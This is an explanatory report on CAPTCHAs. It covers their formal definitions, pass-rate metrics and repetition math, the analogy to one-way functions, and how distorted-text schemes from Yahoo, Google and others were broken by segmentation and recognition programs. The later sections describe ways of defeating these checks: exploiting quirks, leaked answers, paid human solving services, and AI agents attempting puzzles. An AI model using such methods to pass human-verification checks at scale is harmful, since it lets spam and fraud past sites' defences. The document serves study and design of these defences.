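# Can AI solve the one-way puzzles behind CAPTCHAs, including puzzles about meaning?

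## What a CAPTCHA is and how its success is measured

A CAPTCHA is a test that a program can generate and mark, and that most people pass but current programs fail. Websites use it to tell whether a visitor is a person or a program. In *Telling Humans and Computers Apart Automatically*, von Ahn, Blum and Langford (2004) acknowledged that this definition seems paradoxical, because the program must set a test that it could not pass itself.

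A program can generate and mark a puzzle that it cannot solve, because it stores the answer before it draws the picture. The generator, which is the program that produces the puzzle, might pick the word "spade" from a list and draw it in bent, blotchy letters. Marking only requires comparing what the visitor typed with the stored word, so only the visitor has to read the letters.

CAPTCHA stands for Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart. In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a human judge questions a person and a machine over a text link and tries to work out which is which. A CAPTCHA has the same aim, but the judge is a computer. "Public" refers to the code and data, which von Ahn and colleagues wanted to be open. The puzzle should still work against someone who knows everything about how the generator works except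 the random choices behind each new puzzle.

Most of the abuse that CAPTCHAs are meant to stop is harmful only in bulk. In November 1999, the technology site Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their school thousands of times, and students at MIT then wrote their own. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while every other school had fewer than 1,000 (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, *CAPTCHA*, 2003). Programs also opened thousands of accounts a minute at free email services.

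Later lists of uses are longer but similar. *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses* (Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell, 2011) mentions Gmail keeping out automated spammers, eBay keeping out floods of scams and Facebook limiting fake profiles. *Gotta CAPTCHA 'Em All* (Guerar, Verderame and colleagues, 2021) adds stopping programs that buy tickets for resale or try stolen usernames and passwords in bulk, which is called credential stuffing. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the premise as economic, because the task should take a person little effort but require substantial resources from software, which anyone working at machine speed has to spend repeatedly.

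The puzzles can look very different from one another. The first of the four examples below is a real system, and the other three are simple made-up cases.

- Distorted text: Gimpy, an early CAPTCHA from Carnegie Mellon, draws seven dictionary words in one warped image. The visitor has to type three of them.
- Choosing pictures: nine photographs appear in a grid, and the visitor has to click every one that contains a bicycle.
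- Matching nouns to adjectives: the nouns are "lemon", "razor" and "pillow", the adjectives are "soft", "sour" and "sharp", and the visitor has to pair them up. All six words are in ordinary, legible type.
- Finding the unsafe scene: four pictures show the same kitchen. In one of them a tea towel hangs over a lit gas ring, and the visitor has to click that one.

Naor's unpublished 1996 manuscript, *Verification of a human in the loop*, proposed that a web service should pose a problem that people find easy and the best programs often get wrong. It did not include a finished test. Andrei Broder and colleagues built the first working one in 1997 for the search engine AltaVista, where people were submitting web addresses automatically to push sites up the rankings. Broder later reported that such submissions fell by over 95%, according to *Human Interactive Proofs and Document Image Analysis*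 (Baird and Popat, 2002). In September 2000 Udi Manber of Yahoo asked Manuel Blum's group at Carnegie Mellon how to deal with advertising programs in Yahoo's chat rooms. The group coined the word CAPTCHA and built a test called Gimpy, and Yahoo adopted a simplified version with one word per image.

### The measures

Blum's group wanted a test that would accept virtually all people and reject virtually all machines. We need a few terms to measure how close a test comes to that goal, and the kitchen puzzle can illustrate them.

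Suppose a site makes 100 kitchen puzzles with four pictures each. People get 95 of them right, so the human pass rate is 95%. The best available program gets 40 right, so the machine pass rate is 40%. The success gap is the human pass rate minus the best machine pass rate on the same puzzles, which is 55 percentage points in this example. A program that clicks at random will get about 25 right, so the guess rate is 25%.

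The guess rate limits the success gap, because any program can fall back on guessing. With four pictures, a guess is right 25% of the time, so the gap can't exceed 75 percentage points even if every person passes. The noun-adjective puzzle has six possible pairings, which gives a guess rate of about 17%. In the bicycle grid, a visitor can click or leave each of nine pictures, which makes 512 combinations and a guess rate of about 0.2%. Typed text can allow many more answers. Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005) noted in *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* that eight keystrokes allow more than 1,000 billion ("human interaction proof" is another term for a CAPTCHA). The number is much smaller if the answers are ordinary words. Yahoo's one-word puzzle drew on a list of about 561, so a blind guess would pass about once in 561 tries.

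Von Ahn and colleagues pointed out that a program can do better than uniform guessing by always giving the most likely answer. If the generator puts the dangerous kitchen in the top left corner 40 times out of 100, a program that always clicks there scores 40%. That would account for the whole machine pass rate in the example above, even if the program couldn't recognize a dangerous kitchen.

The human pass rate also has a weakness, because it can only be measured by testing people and it depends on who is tested. Von Ahn and colleagues noted that colour-blind visitors may do badly on a puzzle that relies on colour, and that a person's first language can also affect the result.

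Recent papers usually report Pass@1, the pass rate on the first attempt. The success gap between people and programs depends on which puzzles are used and when the programs are tested. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, May 2025) covers 20 kinds of modern puzzle and reports a human pass rate of 93.3%. The best program, built on OpenAI's o3 model, had a Pass@1 of 40.0%, a gap of 53.3 points. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, February 2026), by much the same group, reports that newer models passed one of the harder puzzles of this older type 80 to 90% of the time, and an easier one every time. On new puzzles the group designed, people passed 98.8% of the time and the best program 5.9%, which restored a gap of 92.9 points.

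A reported success rate can also rest on very few attempts. The programs in *Open CaptchaWorld* tried each of the 20 kinds of puzzle once, so a score of 40.0% appears to mean eight passes out of 20. A sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to about 60%. Bursztein and colleagues had asked for at least 1,000 test puzzles, none of which the solver had seen during training, so that a lucky pass on one easy puzzle could not decide the result.

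### Why a low machine pass rate can still be too high

Even a program with a machine pass rate of 1% may be successful, because it can try again. It passes once in every hundred attempts on average, so a million attempts get it about 10,000 email accounts. If a site gives a new random puzzle each time and doesn't limit attempts, a program with the 5.9% Pass@1 in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* has roughly a 70% chance of passing at least once in twenty attempts.

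The cost of an attempt helps determine how high a pass rate an attacker needs. If one attempt costs *c* and one pass is worth *v*, the attack is profitable whenever the machine pass rate is above *c*/*v*. For example, if an attempt costs a thousandth of a cent and an account is worth one cent, the break-even rate is 0.1%, and a program with a 1% pass rate earns ten times what it spends.

For similar reasons, Chellapilla and colleagues warned that pass rates of 90% for people and 1% for machines might not be good enough. They asked for a human pass rate approaching 90% and a machine pass rate of no more than 1 in 10,000, depending on the cost of the attack and the value of the service. They argued partly that spammers can always hire people to solve the puzzles, which limits how much any puzzle can cost a spammer. They estimated that a puzzle at email sign-up adds at most about 0.002 cents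 to the cost of each spam message, at a time when a message was worth at least about 0.0025 cents and often five to ten times that. On those figures, spam would have remained profitable, though less so, even if no program could solve the puzzle.

Bursztein and colleagues thought 1 in 10,000 too ambitious, since random guesses can succeed, and counted a CAPTCHA as broken once a program reached 1%. Blind guessing from Yahoo's list of 561 words succeeds about 0.18% of the time, which is 18 times the limit set by Chellapilla and colleagues but well below 1%. The right threshold depends on what the CAPTCHA protects. A forum that wants less junk can tolerate a pass rate that would be disastrous for a bank. Liu and colleagues, who have sensitive data in mind, want the machine pass rate close to zero because a single pass may be enough to cause harm.

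Sites can also limit attempts, for instance by capping how many can come from one internet address, which gives a solver a reason to skip puzzles it might get wrong. To account for skipping, Bursztein and colleagues separated coverage, the share of puzzles attempted, from precision, the share of answers that are right. A solver that sees 1,000 puzzles, answers 100 and gets 60 right has a coverage of 10% and a precision of 60%. Its pass rate over all the puzzles is only 6%, but it would appear fairly accurate on a site that counts wrong answers.

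Repetition can help the defender as well. Von Ahn and colleagues observed that if a program passes one puzzle 10% of the time, requiring two passes in a row lowers its pass rate to 1%. But it also lowers a human pass rate of 90% to 81%. Requiring any three passes out of five is easier for people, who then pass about 99% of the time, while the program passes about 0.9% of the time, but this takes five puzzles instead of one. The number of puzzles needed rises steeply as the gap between human and program pass rates narrows, and halving the gap can require four times as many. These calculations assume that each try is independent of the others. A program that has mastered one style of puzzle will pass all five if they are all in that style.

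### The solvers

A solver is any program that tries to answer the puzzle without being told the answer. The earliest relevant solvers were character recognition programs, which turn pictures of printed text into typed text. Offices used them to scan documents, and AltaVista designed its system to defeat only those that anyone could buy.

Trained image classifiers came next. They learn from thousands of labelled pictures, then sort new pictures into the categories they have learned. A vision-language model is more general. It takes images and text as input and answers in text, so it can attempt a puzzle from the instructions alone. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes the trade-off between the two; the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) reprinted its abstract in *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs*. Specialised detectors, which are closely related to classifiers, answer within milliseconds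 but only for the categories they were trained on. Programs built on vision-language models need no such training, but they take as much time and computing to solve the hundredth puzzle of a familiar kind as the first.

A computer-use agent is an AI model, often a vision-language model, that operates a browser or desktop. It looks at the screen, clicks, drags or types, then looks again and continues. In *HLL* (2026), a set of tests for such agents, a run ends when the agent submits an answer, reaches its action limit or runs out of time. Some tests require only the right answer, while others also require the agent to pass checks on the actions it took.

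An agent can therefore fail a puzzle without having misread it. Liu and colleagues describe one attempt in which the agent had to drag jigsaw pieces into place. It scrolled around the page, never dragged anything, and pressed Submit at the sixth step.

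## Why a puzzle can be easier to make than to solve

Multiplying 47 by 89 takes under a minute with a pencil and gives 4,183. Finding the two primes from 4,183 alone takes longer. Someone who tries dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on will fail fourteen times before reaching 47. The difference grows quickly with the size of the numbers. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives two 135-digit primes and their 270-digit product. A laptop can multiply the primes almost instantly, but finding them from the product took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work of 30 graphics processors running for a year, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026).

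Cryptographers call a function one-way if it is easy to compute but would take far too much computation to reverse. Multiplying large primes is the standard example. According to Scientific American, in 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of numbers, each the product of secret primes, and offered cash prizes for factoring them. The company didn't have to be good at factoring to set these puzzles, because it started from the primes.

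Nobody has proved that factoring must be slow. We call a puzzle impractical to reverse because the known methods take too much computation, but better methods can be discovered. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the systems.

A CAPTCHA needs a puzzle that is hard for programs to reverse but easy for people. Factoring would be useless for this, since people can't do it either. With distorted text, the forward step is to pick a word and distort an image of it, and the backward step is to read the word from the image.

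### The 2003 definitions

Von Ahn and colleagues tried to treat such puzzles the way cryptographers treat codes. A cryptographer states exactly which problem is assumed to be hard, then proves that anyone who breaks the code could also solve that problem. This proof is called a reduction.

The hard problem here is an AI problem, defined as a triple (*S*, *D*, *f*). *S* is the set of possible questions, *D* gives the probability of each, and *f* gives the right answers. For distorted text, *S* would contain every picture the generator might draw, and *f* would map a distorted picture of "spade" to the word "spade". Some fraction of people must be able to answer correctly with a probability greater than a set threshold, δ. They can take as long as they need, even hundreds of years.

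An AI problem is (δ, τ)-hard if no current program gets at least a fraction δ of the answers right within time τ, and AI researchers agree that such a program is hard to find. Hardness therefore depends on the date, and a problem that was hard in 2003 can stop being hard without changing.

In an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA, at least a share α of people must each pass with probability greater than β. Any program that passes with probability greater than η must provide a way to solve some (δ, τ)-hard AI problem. That is, a second program that can call the first any number of times must, together with it, reach the success rate δ within the time τ. For example, if α = 0.95, β = 0.9 and η = 0.01, at least 95% of people pass more than 90% of the time, and anyone whose program passes more than 1% of the time can use it to solve a problem that AI researchers thought was out of reach.

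The definition requires an underlying AI problem, and the paper's problem family P2 is a way to make one. The generator picks an image *i* from a collection *I* and a transformation *t* from a collection *T*. It then shows the transformed image *t*(*i*) and asks for the label of *i*, which might be the word in the picture or the name of the object. Animal-PIX, for example, showed a distorted picture of a common animal and offered twenty names to choose from.

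PIX is the general name for a test that asks visitors P2 questions with a time limit. The PIX theorem states that if P2 is (δ, τ)-hard for a given *I*, *T* and set of labels, and enough people can pass the test, then the test is a CAPTCHA that no program should pass with probability greater than δ. The proof is almost immediate, because passing the test and solving the AI problem are the same task. The theorem assumes that P2 is hard and doesn't prove it, so the test's security depends on whether P2 is hard for those particular images and transformations.

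A second test in the paper, MATCHA, shows a reduction that takes more work. The visitor sees a plain image and a transformed one and has to decide whether the second comes from the first. A correct "same" passes, and a correct "different" leads to another round. Suppose someone has a program that is good at this. To find out which of *n* images a transformed picture came from, they can run the program on the picture alongside each of the *n* images in turn, then choose at random among those that it marks as matches. Von Ahn and colleagues prove that a program with success η finds the right image with probability at least

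η / (1 + 2*n*(1 − η)).

With 1,000 images and a program that passes 99% of the time, that comes to about 4.7%. This is 47 times better than picking an image at random, but far below 99%, because even a low rate of false matches adds up over 999 wrong images. MATCHA also has a guess rate of at least 50%, because a program that always answers "same" passes half the time.

### Why the transformations matter most

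Von Ahn and colleagues remark that these problems are hard mostly because of *T*. They expect a program to be able to list every image in *I*. If it can also list every transformation, it can make all the possible pictures in advance and look up the one it is shown. Yahoo's 561 words with 1,000 possible distortions would give only 561,000 pictures, which a computer could easily list. If the distortion instead has twenty settings with ten values each, there are 10^20 versions of every word, which is too many to list.

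As well as producing many different pictures, the transformations have to defeat simple checks while leaving the picture easy for people to identify. Rotating a photograph, for example, can give thousands of different pictures, but they all contain nearly the same colours in the same amounts, so a program could identify the photograph by counting colours.

This is a problem for semantic puzzles, which don't distort anything. In the noun-adjective puzzle, the only member of *T* leaves the words unchanged. If the rule that supplies the labels is also public, a solver can apply it directly to what it sees. An unsafe-kitchen puzzle can do better if *i* is a short description, such as "towel over a lit ring", and *t* draws a whole kitchen around it, with a random layout, lighting and camera angle. The drawing then plays the same role as bending did for text, even though every object in the picture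 is clear.

### How the generator knows the answer

Many hard AI problems can't be used as CAPTCHAs, because a program has to produce each question together with its answer. The program can choose the answer first, use labels people have made, or compute the answer from the finished puzzle.

RSA Security and Gimpy both chose the answer first, RSA Security by picking primes and Gimpy by picking words. The only secret is the random choice made for each puzzle, which is useless once that puzzle is over. To pass, the solver has to undo the transformation or find a clue that remains after it.

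Labels made by people are different, because the program never had to produce the picture from the answer. Someone looked at a photograph of a bicycle and typed "bicycle". The label is useful only while the attacker doesn't have it. Von Ahn and colleagues imagine a test that uses a large secret book. It shows the visitor either a paragraph from the book or one written by the best text generator of the time, and asks whether the paragraph makes sense. This might have worked in 2003, but they don't count it as a CAPTCHA. An attacker who got hold of the book could pass by looking paragraphs up, without any advance in AI.

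An attacker can also copy a collection just by requesting puzzles. KittenAuth asked visitors to pick out the kittens among nine animal photographs. *Remotely Telling Humans and Computers Apart* (Hernandez-Castro and Ribagorda, 2009) reports that it had fewer than 100 photographs in total. If a site draws nine photographs at random from 100 for each puzzle, an attacker who looks at 50 puzzles will see about 99% of the photographs and can label them by hand in a few minutes. A bigger collection takes longer to copy. Distorting each photograph before showing it, as Animal-PIX did, makes copying less useful, but then the protection comes from the distortion again.

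If a generator computes each answer from the puzzle and its code is public, solving the puzzle is no harder than making it. For example, if the generator writes down "17 × 23" and multiplies to get 391, an attacker can run the same multiplication. Any program that takes in a puzzle and returns its answer is a solver, so publishing the generator gives everyone that solver. The generator could gain a little by working on each puzzle for longer than a visitor is allowed, but an attacker can rent more computers.

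Hernandez-Castro and Ribagorda describe a real puzzle of this type, which protected a service that supplied random numbers. Visitors had to work out a mathematical expression. Computers are good at arithmetic, so the only obstacle for a program was reading the small, blurry type.

Semantic puzzles can have the same flaw. If people decide that "sour" goes with "lemon", the generator has human labels. But if a language model decides, the attacker can ask the same model, and a puzzle that seems to test human understanding may only test whether the attacker has access to that model.

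### What cryptography has and CAPTCHAs lack

Von Ahn and colleagues point out that nobody can prove a CAPTCHA is hard for every program, because they count the human brain as a program and the brain passes. A codebreaker has no such working example, because no known creature or machine factors large numbers quickly. A CAPTCHA designer can at most offer evidence that a program that passes is difficult to write.

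They knew this was a weak foundation. They wrote that many AI researchers agreed all hard AI problems would eventually be solved. They replied that ordinary cryptography's foundation was not much stronger, since a quantum computer might one day factor large numbers, and people who relied on 1,024-bit numbers were also only assuming that current methods on current computers couldn't factor them. That last assumption has since weakened, as the public factoring record reached 896 bits in September 2026 with help from Claude, which Ivezic reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

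Cryptographers can make factoring harder by using longer numbers. Going from 1,024 to 2,048 bits makes multiplication somewhat slower and factoring enormously slower. Many cryptosystems have a similar setting, known as a security parameter. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) advised users of newer encryption standards to choose the highest security level that each application can support. CAPTCHAs have no equivalent setting. A designer can bend the letters further, but people still have to read them, and the extra bending may not hinder programs more than it hinders people.

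In one respect, a CAPTCHA is easier to make secure than encryption, because it only has to resist programs for the minute or so in which a visitor answers. An encrypted medical record may have to stay secret for decades, so it must withstand programs that nobody has written yet. If someone writes a program that solves a CAPTCHA, the visitors who passed before then were still people, and the site can switch to another puzzle, provided it has one ready that programs can't solve.

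### What repetition can do

The number of puzzles is the closest thing a CAPTCHA has to a security parameter. The three-out-of-five rule described earlier widened a gap in success rates, and von Ahn and colleagues show that enough rounds can bring any positive gap as close to 100 percentage points as desired.

If a test requires passing at least two of three puzzles, someone who passes a single puzzle with probability *p* gets all three right with probability *p*³, and exactly two right with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). A person with a 90% pass rate on single puzzles therefore passes the whole test 72.9% + 24.3% = 97.2% of the time. A machine with a 10% pass rate passes the test 2.8% of the time, so the gap between them grows from 80 percentage points to 94.4.

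| Pass rate on one puzzle | Pass rate under the two-out-of-three rule |
|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% |
| 80% | 89.6% |
| 40% | 35.2% |
| 10% | 2.8% |

The same rule makes the test worse at telling people from a machine that passes 80% of single puzzles. The machine's pass rate rises to 89.6%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.6. Requiring two correct answers out of three raises the pass rate of any person or program that is right more than half the time. It lowers the pass rate of anyone who is right less than half the time, such as a person who passes only 40% of single puzzles, perhaps because of poor eyesight.

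To separate 90% from 80%, the pass mark has to lie between them, and that takes many more rounds. Hoeffding's bound, a standard result on how far an average of independent trials can stray, gives a safe number. Let *g* be the success gap, written as a fraction, and set the pass mark halfway between the two pass rates. The test misjudges someone only if their average over *m* rounds lands at least *g*/2 away from their true pass rate on the wrong side. The chance of that is at most e^(−*mg*²/2). Setting this equal to 5% gives

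*m* = 2 ln(20) / *g*² ≈ 6 / *g*².

At a gap of 0.8 this comes to about 10 rounds, and at 0.1 it comes to about 600. The bound is higher than necessary, since three rounds were enough in the first example and a closer estimate for the 0.1 gap between 90% and 80% is about 140. But even 140 puzzles at ten seconds each would take about 23 minutes, which is a long time to spend signing up for an email account.

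If machines do as well as people, *g* is zero and adding rounds won't separate the two. If machines do better, a longer test lets them in more reliably.

### Does a broken CAPTCHA mean a solved AI problem?

Von Ahn and colleagues argued that CAPTCHAs are useful whether or not programs can solve them. Websites can use an unsolved CAPTCHA to tell people from programs, and anyone who writes a program that solves one has solved a useful AI problem. They contrasted this with factoring, where the main use of a better method is to break codes.

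They backed up the claim with an application in which a P2 solver helps hide messages in pictures. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a secret bit, 0 or 1, while a censor distorts every picture that passes between them. Alice and Bob share a key that assigns a 0 or a 1 to each label. Alice draws a picture at random and sends it if the key assigns its label the secret bit. Otherwise she draws a second picture and sends that one, whatever its bit. Bob uses a P2 solver to recover the label despite the distortion. With twenty equally common labels and a solver that is right 80% of the time, Bob gets the intended bit about 69% of the time. Alice repeats this with many pictures, and Bob takes the majority bit. With a more accurate solver, they would need fewer pictures.

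An actual break may not produce anything so useful. For PIX puzzles the reduction can't fail, so the weak point is the claim that the AI problem was hard. That claim covers only one collection of images and one set of transformations, including any quirks in them, so a program that exploits a quirk solves the problem as defined just as fully as one that recognizes what the images show.

Hernandez-Castro and Ribagorda found that most broken CAPTCHAs had been broken in ways like this. They distinguish the path the designer expected a solver to take from the path solvers took. The mathematical puzzle used only one-digit figures and often required trigonometric derivatives at points where the answer was zero or another small whole number. Blind answers were correct up to 93% of the time on some types of question, and breaking the puzzle required no progress in mathematics or in reading blurry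 type.

A subtler case involved Asirra, which asked visitors to sort photographs of cats and dogs. Hernandez-Castro and Ribagorda took about 25,000 of its photographs, half of each animal, and trained a simple program using only the size of each image file, not the picture itself. It named the right animal over 58% of the time. At 58% accuracy, it would pass a twelve-photograph puzzle only about 0.14% of the time, but that is roughly six times the pass rate from coin flips.

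Some sites had made the cruder mistake of putting the encoded answer in the web address or a form field. The theorem doesn't apply to these sites, because it assumes that the solver receives only the transformed picture and the list of possible labels.

Attackers can also succeed with pass rates lower than those researchers consider hard to reach. Hernandez-Castro and Ribagorda give the example of an AI problem that is difficult to solve more than 15% of the time. Under the PIX theorem, such a problem gives a CAPTCHA with η = 0.15, so a program could pass 5% of the time even if the problem is as hard as researchers believed.

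An attacker may not need a program that can solve the puzzles. *Typer vs. CAPTCHA* (Zhang, Hei and Wang, 2019) describes services that forward each puzzle to a paid worker and send back the answer, usually for less than a dollar per thousand puzzles. This gets the attacker past the CAPTCHA but leaves the AI problem unsolved.

The win-win argument therefore works best when the puzzle draws on a broad range of images and transformations, the answers are evenly spread, and only the picture can be used to work them out. Hernandez-Castro and Ribagorda proposed checking the answers before a puzzle goes into use. The designer would generate a large set of puzzles with their answers, then run statistical tools and general-purpose learning programs over them to look for unevenly spread answers or for links between answers and superficial features such as file size. Any such pattern would offer an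 easy way to attack the puzzle, though a puzzle that passed the check might still be easy to solve.

Even when a program beats a puzzle without exploiting an obvious flaw, the result can be hard to interpret. By 2003 Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik had a program that passed Yahoo's one-word puzzle about 80% of the time, and they regarded it as significant progress in text recognition. Von Ahn and colleagues welcomed it as an example of their argument, but acknowledged they had no formal proof that a program that passed Yahoo's puzzle could read words distorted in any other way.

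## How distorted text created the gap, and how machines learned to read it

A typical generator of distorted text works in six steps. Suppose it makes six-character strings from the 26 capital letters and ten digits.

1. It draws a random string, such as 7VVKE3.
2. It renders the string as a picture, with a slightly different size, tilt and height for each character.
3. It warps the picture so that the characters bend and ripple.
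4. It crowds the characters together until they touch.
5. It adds clutter, such as lines and arcs in the same colour as the text.
6. It stores the string and sends the visitor only the picture.

The generator picks six characters at random from a set of 36. This allows 36^6 strings, or about 2.2 billion, so a blind guess almost never passes. A generator that draws real words, as Yahoo's did, loses most of this protection, but one that leaves out easily confused characters loses much less. Chellapilla and colleagues dropped I, O, Q, 0 and 1 from their tests, and the remaining 31 characters would still allow about 888 million six-character strings.

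Rendering tilted text takes only a font and a few random numbers. The tilt is also fairly easy to undo, because a tilted K still looks like a K. Designers usually keep the tilt under 45 degrees, since a 6 turned too far looks like a 9, and an M looks like a W.

To warp the picture, the generator gives every pixel a random push, smooths the pushes so that neighbouring pixels move together, and redraws the picture. Heavy smoothing bends whole characters, which defeats programs that match stored letters against the picture. Lighter smoothing makes ripples about as wide as a pen stroke, which disrupts programs that rely on stroke thickness. Chellapilla and colleagues call the first global warp and the second local warp. The solver isn't given the pushes, so a shape with a slightly rounded bottom might be a V that the warp softened or a U that it pinched.

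The generator crowds characters with a simple subtraction that moves each one a few pixels to the left. Once the characters touch, the solver has to read one long shape with no boundaries between them. The VV in the example might be a W, so the solver may not know how many characters to look for.

Clutter destroys information because a black pixel looks the same whether it came from a letter, an arc or both. Arcs in the background colour cut gaps in the letters, so an E can lose its bottom bar and look like an F.

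All this takes so little computing that by 2005 an ordinary desktop processor could make more than 300 eight-character pictures a second. That is still far too slow to list every picture in advance. Making just one picture of each of the 2.2 billion strings would take about 84 days, and each string has a practically endless number of distorted versions.

Reading distorted text belongs to the P2 family of problems from the previous section. Von Ahn and colleagues considered it a somewhat easy case because the solver only has to distinguish 62 characters (capital letters, small letters and digits).

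To pass, though, the solver must get every character right. If it reads each one correctly with probability *r* and its errors are independent, it passes a six-character puzzle with probability *r*^6.

| Accuracy per character | Pass rate on six characters |
|---|---|
| 46% | 1% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 95% | 74% |
| 99% | 94% |

Longer strings make this harder for programs, but also for people. In the first row, a solver that misreads more than half of all characters can still pass 1% of the time, which may be enough for an attacker who can make many attempts.

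### Finding the characters and reading them

The table covers the case where the solver already knows where each character is. Segmentation means finding where each character begins and ends, and recognition means deciding which character it is. In their 2004 paper *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, Chellapilla and Simard measured the two separately on six schemes that websites were using.

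For each scheme, they labelled 2,500 pictures by hand, using 2,000 to train and test recognition and 500 to test segmentation. Each scheme had a simple segmentation program that cleaned up the picture in a way that suited the scheme, then looked for separate blobs of ink of about the right size. A convolutional neural network then read the blobs. This kind of program learns from labelled examples and looks for the same small patterns, such as corners and curves, all over a picture.

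| Scheme | Average length | Pictures segmented correctly | Characters recognized, once segmented | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 7 | 88.8% | 95.9% | 66.2% |
| Register.com | 5 | 95.4% | 87.1% | 47.8% |
| Yahoo, second version | 5 | 58.4% | 95.2% | 45.7% |
| Yahoo, first version (EZ-Gimpy) | 4.8 | 56.2% | 90.3% | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 6.23 | 16.6% | 82.3% | 4.9% |
| Google | 6.5 | 10.2% | 89.3% | 4.9% |

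The pass rate is the segmentation rate multiplied by the recognition rate once for each character. For Mailblocks that is 0.888 × 0.959^7, or 66.2%. Chellapilla and Simard didn't use word lists, which would have helped on the schemes that used dictionary words or pronounceable strings.

Google's scheme had no arcs or background patterns. It warped the text and set the letters so close together that they often touched. The network read 89.3% of characters correctly when it received them one at a time, but the segmentation program could rarely separate them. The solver's overall pass rate was 4.9%. Perfect recognition would have raised that only to 10.2%, compared with about 48% for perfect segmentation. Even 4.9% was about 490 times the 1 in 10,000 pass rate that Chellapilla and Simard considered acceptable.

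Segmentation is harder partly because the solver has to try many positions, and partly because most of what it finds there isn't a character. It might be half a K, the gap between two letters, or an arc joined to the leg of an M. A network can learn what 36 characters look like, but there are too many kinds of scrap to show it an example of each, so it tends to mistake scraps for characters. If it reports 20 possible characters in a picture that contains eight, the solver has 125,970 ways to choose eight of them.

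In *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition*, Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005) then removed segmentation from the comparison by showing people and a network one character at a time, each in its own box. They tested seven kinds of warp and clutter. The 44 people all worked at a large software company. For each test, a program made 110,000 distorted characters, and the network trained on 90,000 of them.

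The network matched or outperformed the people in all seven tests. With thin arcs across the characters, its accuracy stayed above 95% even at the highest density, while people's fell quickly once the arcs became dense. Both failed with thick arcs, which left little of each character visible.

The comparison somewhat favoured the network, because it had practised on 90,000 characters with the same kind of distortion and the people had not. But an attacker can give a solver the same practice, so the result meant that distorting single characters no longer offered CAPTCHAs much protection.

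### Crowding the letters, and how much people can read

Designers therefore concentrated on segmentation. Microsoft filled its Hotmail puzzle with arcs that looked like pieces of characters. Chellapilla and colleagues found that, on a similar design, a trained network detected between one and four false characters for every real one. Even with only one false character for each real one, a puzzle with eight real characters would yield sixteen candidates, and there are 12,870 ways to pick eight of them.

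Other companies ran the characters together. Guerar and colleagues describe a 2008 Yahoo scheme that joined the characters with random lines, and a 2010 scheme from the file-sharing site Megaupload that overlapped four characters and blanked out the parts where they met. Megaupload relied on people's ability to fill in missing pieces of a familiar shape. Researchers broke its scheme the same year by finding the fragments of each character and merging them.

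All these designs have to remain legible. In 2005 Chellapilla and colleagues tested how much distortion 76 people could read, using strings of eight characters. With plain text, 73 people read every character correctly and the other three missed one each. People read at least 99% of characters correctly at every rotation up to 45 degrees. On the researchers' scale for global warp, they did well up to 270 and then got much worse. With local warp, they did well up to 45 and very badly from 70. Each level used only one picture, so the exact points where people began to fail are uncertain.

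The network was still reading about 96.5% of single characters at a local warp of 80, and about 92% at a global warp of 360. A designer who kept turning up the warp would have shut out people long before programs. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial CAPTCHAs*, describe the same trade-off, in which more distortion and clutter makes text safer but significantly less usable. (They propose adding noise aimed specifically at neural networks, which a later section covers.)

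Chellapilla and colleagues hoped for a "sweet spot" where puzzles are hard for programs and easy for people, but warned that it might not exist. They also expected it to shrink, because programs keep improving while people don't get better at reading distorted letters.

Their own new designs left little room to distort text further without making people fail too often. In a test with 38 people, accuracy was above 91% on the milder of two crowded designs and above 89% on the harder one. They considered this very high, but it was measured per character. If errors were independent, 91% accuracy per character would mean passing only 47% of eight-character puzzles, and passing 90% of them would take nearly 99% accuracy. The real pass rate was probably higher than 47%, since errors tend to cluster in the worst pictures.

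The tests also showed that people read at least 92% of characters when thick arcs ran between the characters without crossing them, but struggled when many thick arcs crossed the text. So Microsoft kept the thick arcs in its puzzle away from the letters, which later helped attackers.

### How the schemes fell

Some early breaks avoided segmentation. In *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (2003), Mori and Malik reported two programs that could read EZ-Gimpy, the one-word puzzle Yahoo was using. Both compare shapes by picking out points along the edges in a picture and recording, for each point, roughly where the other edge points lie and which way the edges run. The record is more detailed for nearby points than for distant ones. It changes only a little when a letter bends, so the programs can match a warped K to a clean one.

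The first program looked for single letters, linked neighbouring ones into possible strings and kept the strings that appeared in Yahoo's 561-word dictionary. It read 158 of 191 test pictures correctly, or 83%. The second compared whole words, without having to find the boundaries between letters. It read 176 of the same pictures correctly, or 92%.

Gimpy was harder because each picture held ten words, some repeated, printed in pairs, one word on top of the other. A visitor had to name three. Even people found it nearly impossible to read single letters cut from these pictures. The program used the first or last two letters of a word to narrow a 411-word dictionary to a shortlist. It then guessed one word of a pair, removed the lines that belonged to it and looked for the other word in what remained.

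It passed 33% of the time, but on only 24 pictures, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 53%. Naming three words correctly is hard in itself. As Mori and Malik explained in *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, a program that gets each word right 70% of the time would name all three only about 34% of the time.

Both puzzles drew on short public word lists, and the programs depended on those lists. But Mori and Malik hadn't built their method for CAPTCHAs, and they used the same ideas to find people in photographs, where a program has to connect hands, elbows and faces much as it connects letters into a word. According to *Up to the Challenge*, an article in SIAM News, Manuel Blum was delighted that such a general technique had worked. Udi Manber of Yahoo said that as an academic he thought it was nice, but "with my Yahoo hat on, there's more work to be done."

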